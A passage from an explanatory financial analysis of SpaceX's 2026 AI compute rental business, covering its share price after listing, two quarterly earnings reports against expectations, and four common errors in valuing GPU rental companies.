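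Granda acknowledges this weakness, describing the value of the AI business as a bet on "the compute shortage persisting and the contracts holding". Without the growth adjustment, Granda's median total for SpaceX is much lower, at $289 billion. Across all percentiles, with and without the adjustment, the total ranges from $289 billion to $4.9 trillion.

### What the share price shows about rental

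SpaceX sold its shares at $135. They opened at $150 on June 12, rose as high as $176 and closed at about $161, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Wall Street Milestone* (2026). They reached $225 the following week, then closed below $150 on July 7, the day the banks published their targets, Evans reports. By the middle of July, the price had fallen to about $125, according to The Motley Fool's *Morgan Stanley Set a $300 Price Target on Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock*.

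The fall in SpaceX's share price from $225 to $125 reduced its market value by about $1.3 trillion. That is more than four times what the Anthropic and Google contracts would be worth even with a permanent premium, and investors knew about both contracts before the shares began trading. Something other than rental income must therefore explain most of the fall. Only about 4% of the shares were available to trade at first, so a small change in demand could move the price a lot.

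Rental was the main source of growth in both earnings reports. Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, compared the second-quarter figures with analysts' expectations, and Gerut did the same for the third quarter.

| | Second quarter, reported August 4 | Third quarter, reported October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $2.6 billion, 27% above expectations | $7.56 billion, 17% above expectations |
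| AI capital expenditure | $15.8 billion, 47.5% above expectations | $16.4 billion |
| Company-wide operating result | $143 million loss | $2.79 billion profit, 20% above expectations |
| Share price afterwards | fell about 14% | rose 7.8% in late trading |

In both quarters, AI revenue was far higher than analysts expected, but the shares fell in August and rose in October. Patra and Kapadia attribute the August fall to heavy spending on AI. By October, analysts had raised their spending forecasts, and SpaceX was making an operating profit. This suggests that investors weigh rental revenue against the cost of new chips.

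Two reports are too few to prove what moved the shares. Starlink also beat expectations both times, so rental may not explain all of the October rise. The August report also allowed insiders to sell 20% of their shares, which may have worried investors. By August 19, after that selling period had begun, the shares had recovered to $140 even though SpaceX had not cut its spending.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 7.77% After Earnings, Exceed TipRanks Range* (2026) gives a late-trading price of $159.28 on October 20, $11.48 above the previous close. The rise added about $156 billion to the company's value. One quarter's rent can't be worth that much, so investors must have raised their expectations for later years or for other businesses. By early December the price was back to about $140, based on a market value of $1.9 trillion, although Anthropic had publicly disclosed its much larger contract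 in the meantime.

A better test would be how the shares move on a day with important rental news and little else, such as an announcement that Anthropic had given notice. If investors expected SpaceX to find new tenants at the same rent, the shares should barely move. If they expected the premium on Anthropic's chips to disappear for good, a fall of a few dollars would be reasonable. A fall of $30 would mean they had been counting on years of rental growth, or that the news had changed their view of the whole AI business.

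### Common errors

Many valuations of rental companies go wrong in one of four ways:

- Applying a software multiple to peak rent. A software company can serve the same customer for years at little extra cost, while a rental company must keep buying chips. At the break-even price, a new rental business is worth only about 2.9 times its yearly revenue. If a valuation uses 10 or 20 times, it should state how long the premium will last or how much profitable capacity the company will add. The error is worst at the top of the market, when both the rent and the multiple are high.
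- Using EBITDA for assets that wear out. A $70,000 GPU that rents at break-even has EBITDA of about $18,500 a year. At 10 times EBITDA, it would appear to be worth $185,000. The right multiple for a chip that earns a steady income for five years and is then worthless is 3.8, at a 10% required return. An investor can spot this error by looking for a high EBITDA margin in a forecast that never subtracts the cost of replacement chips.
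- Counting the same chips twice. The reported $250 billion valuation at which SpaceX acquired xAI already included Colossus. Adding that amount to a separate value for rental would count the Memphis chips twice. It is also wrong to value the same GPUs once for Anthropic's rent and again for the models that Grok could train on them. To check, one can add up the GPUs that each part of the valuation needs and compare the total with the number SpaceX owns or has paid for in the forecast.
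- Treating a run rate as a forecast. In August, SpaceX repeated its target of reaching $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The full fees from Anthropic and Google would provide almost half of that, but both customers can leave during 2027. A valuation that carries December's revenue into 2028 assumes that they stay, or that new tenants pay as much. The error is easy to miss in a spreadsheet, because rent appears as one line that only grows, with no assumption about renewals or the future price of a GPU-hour.
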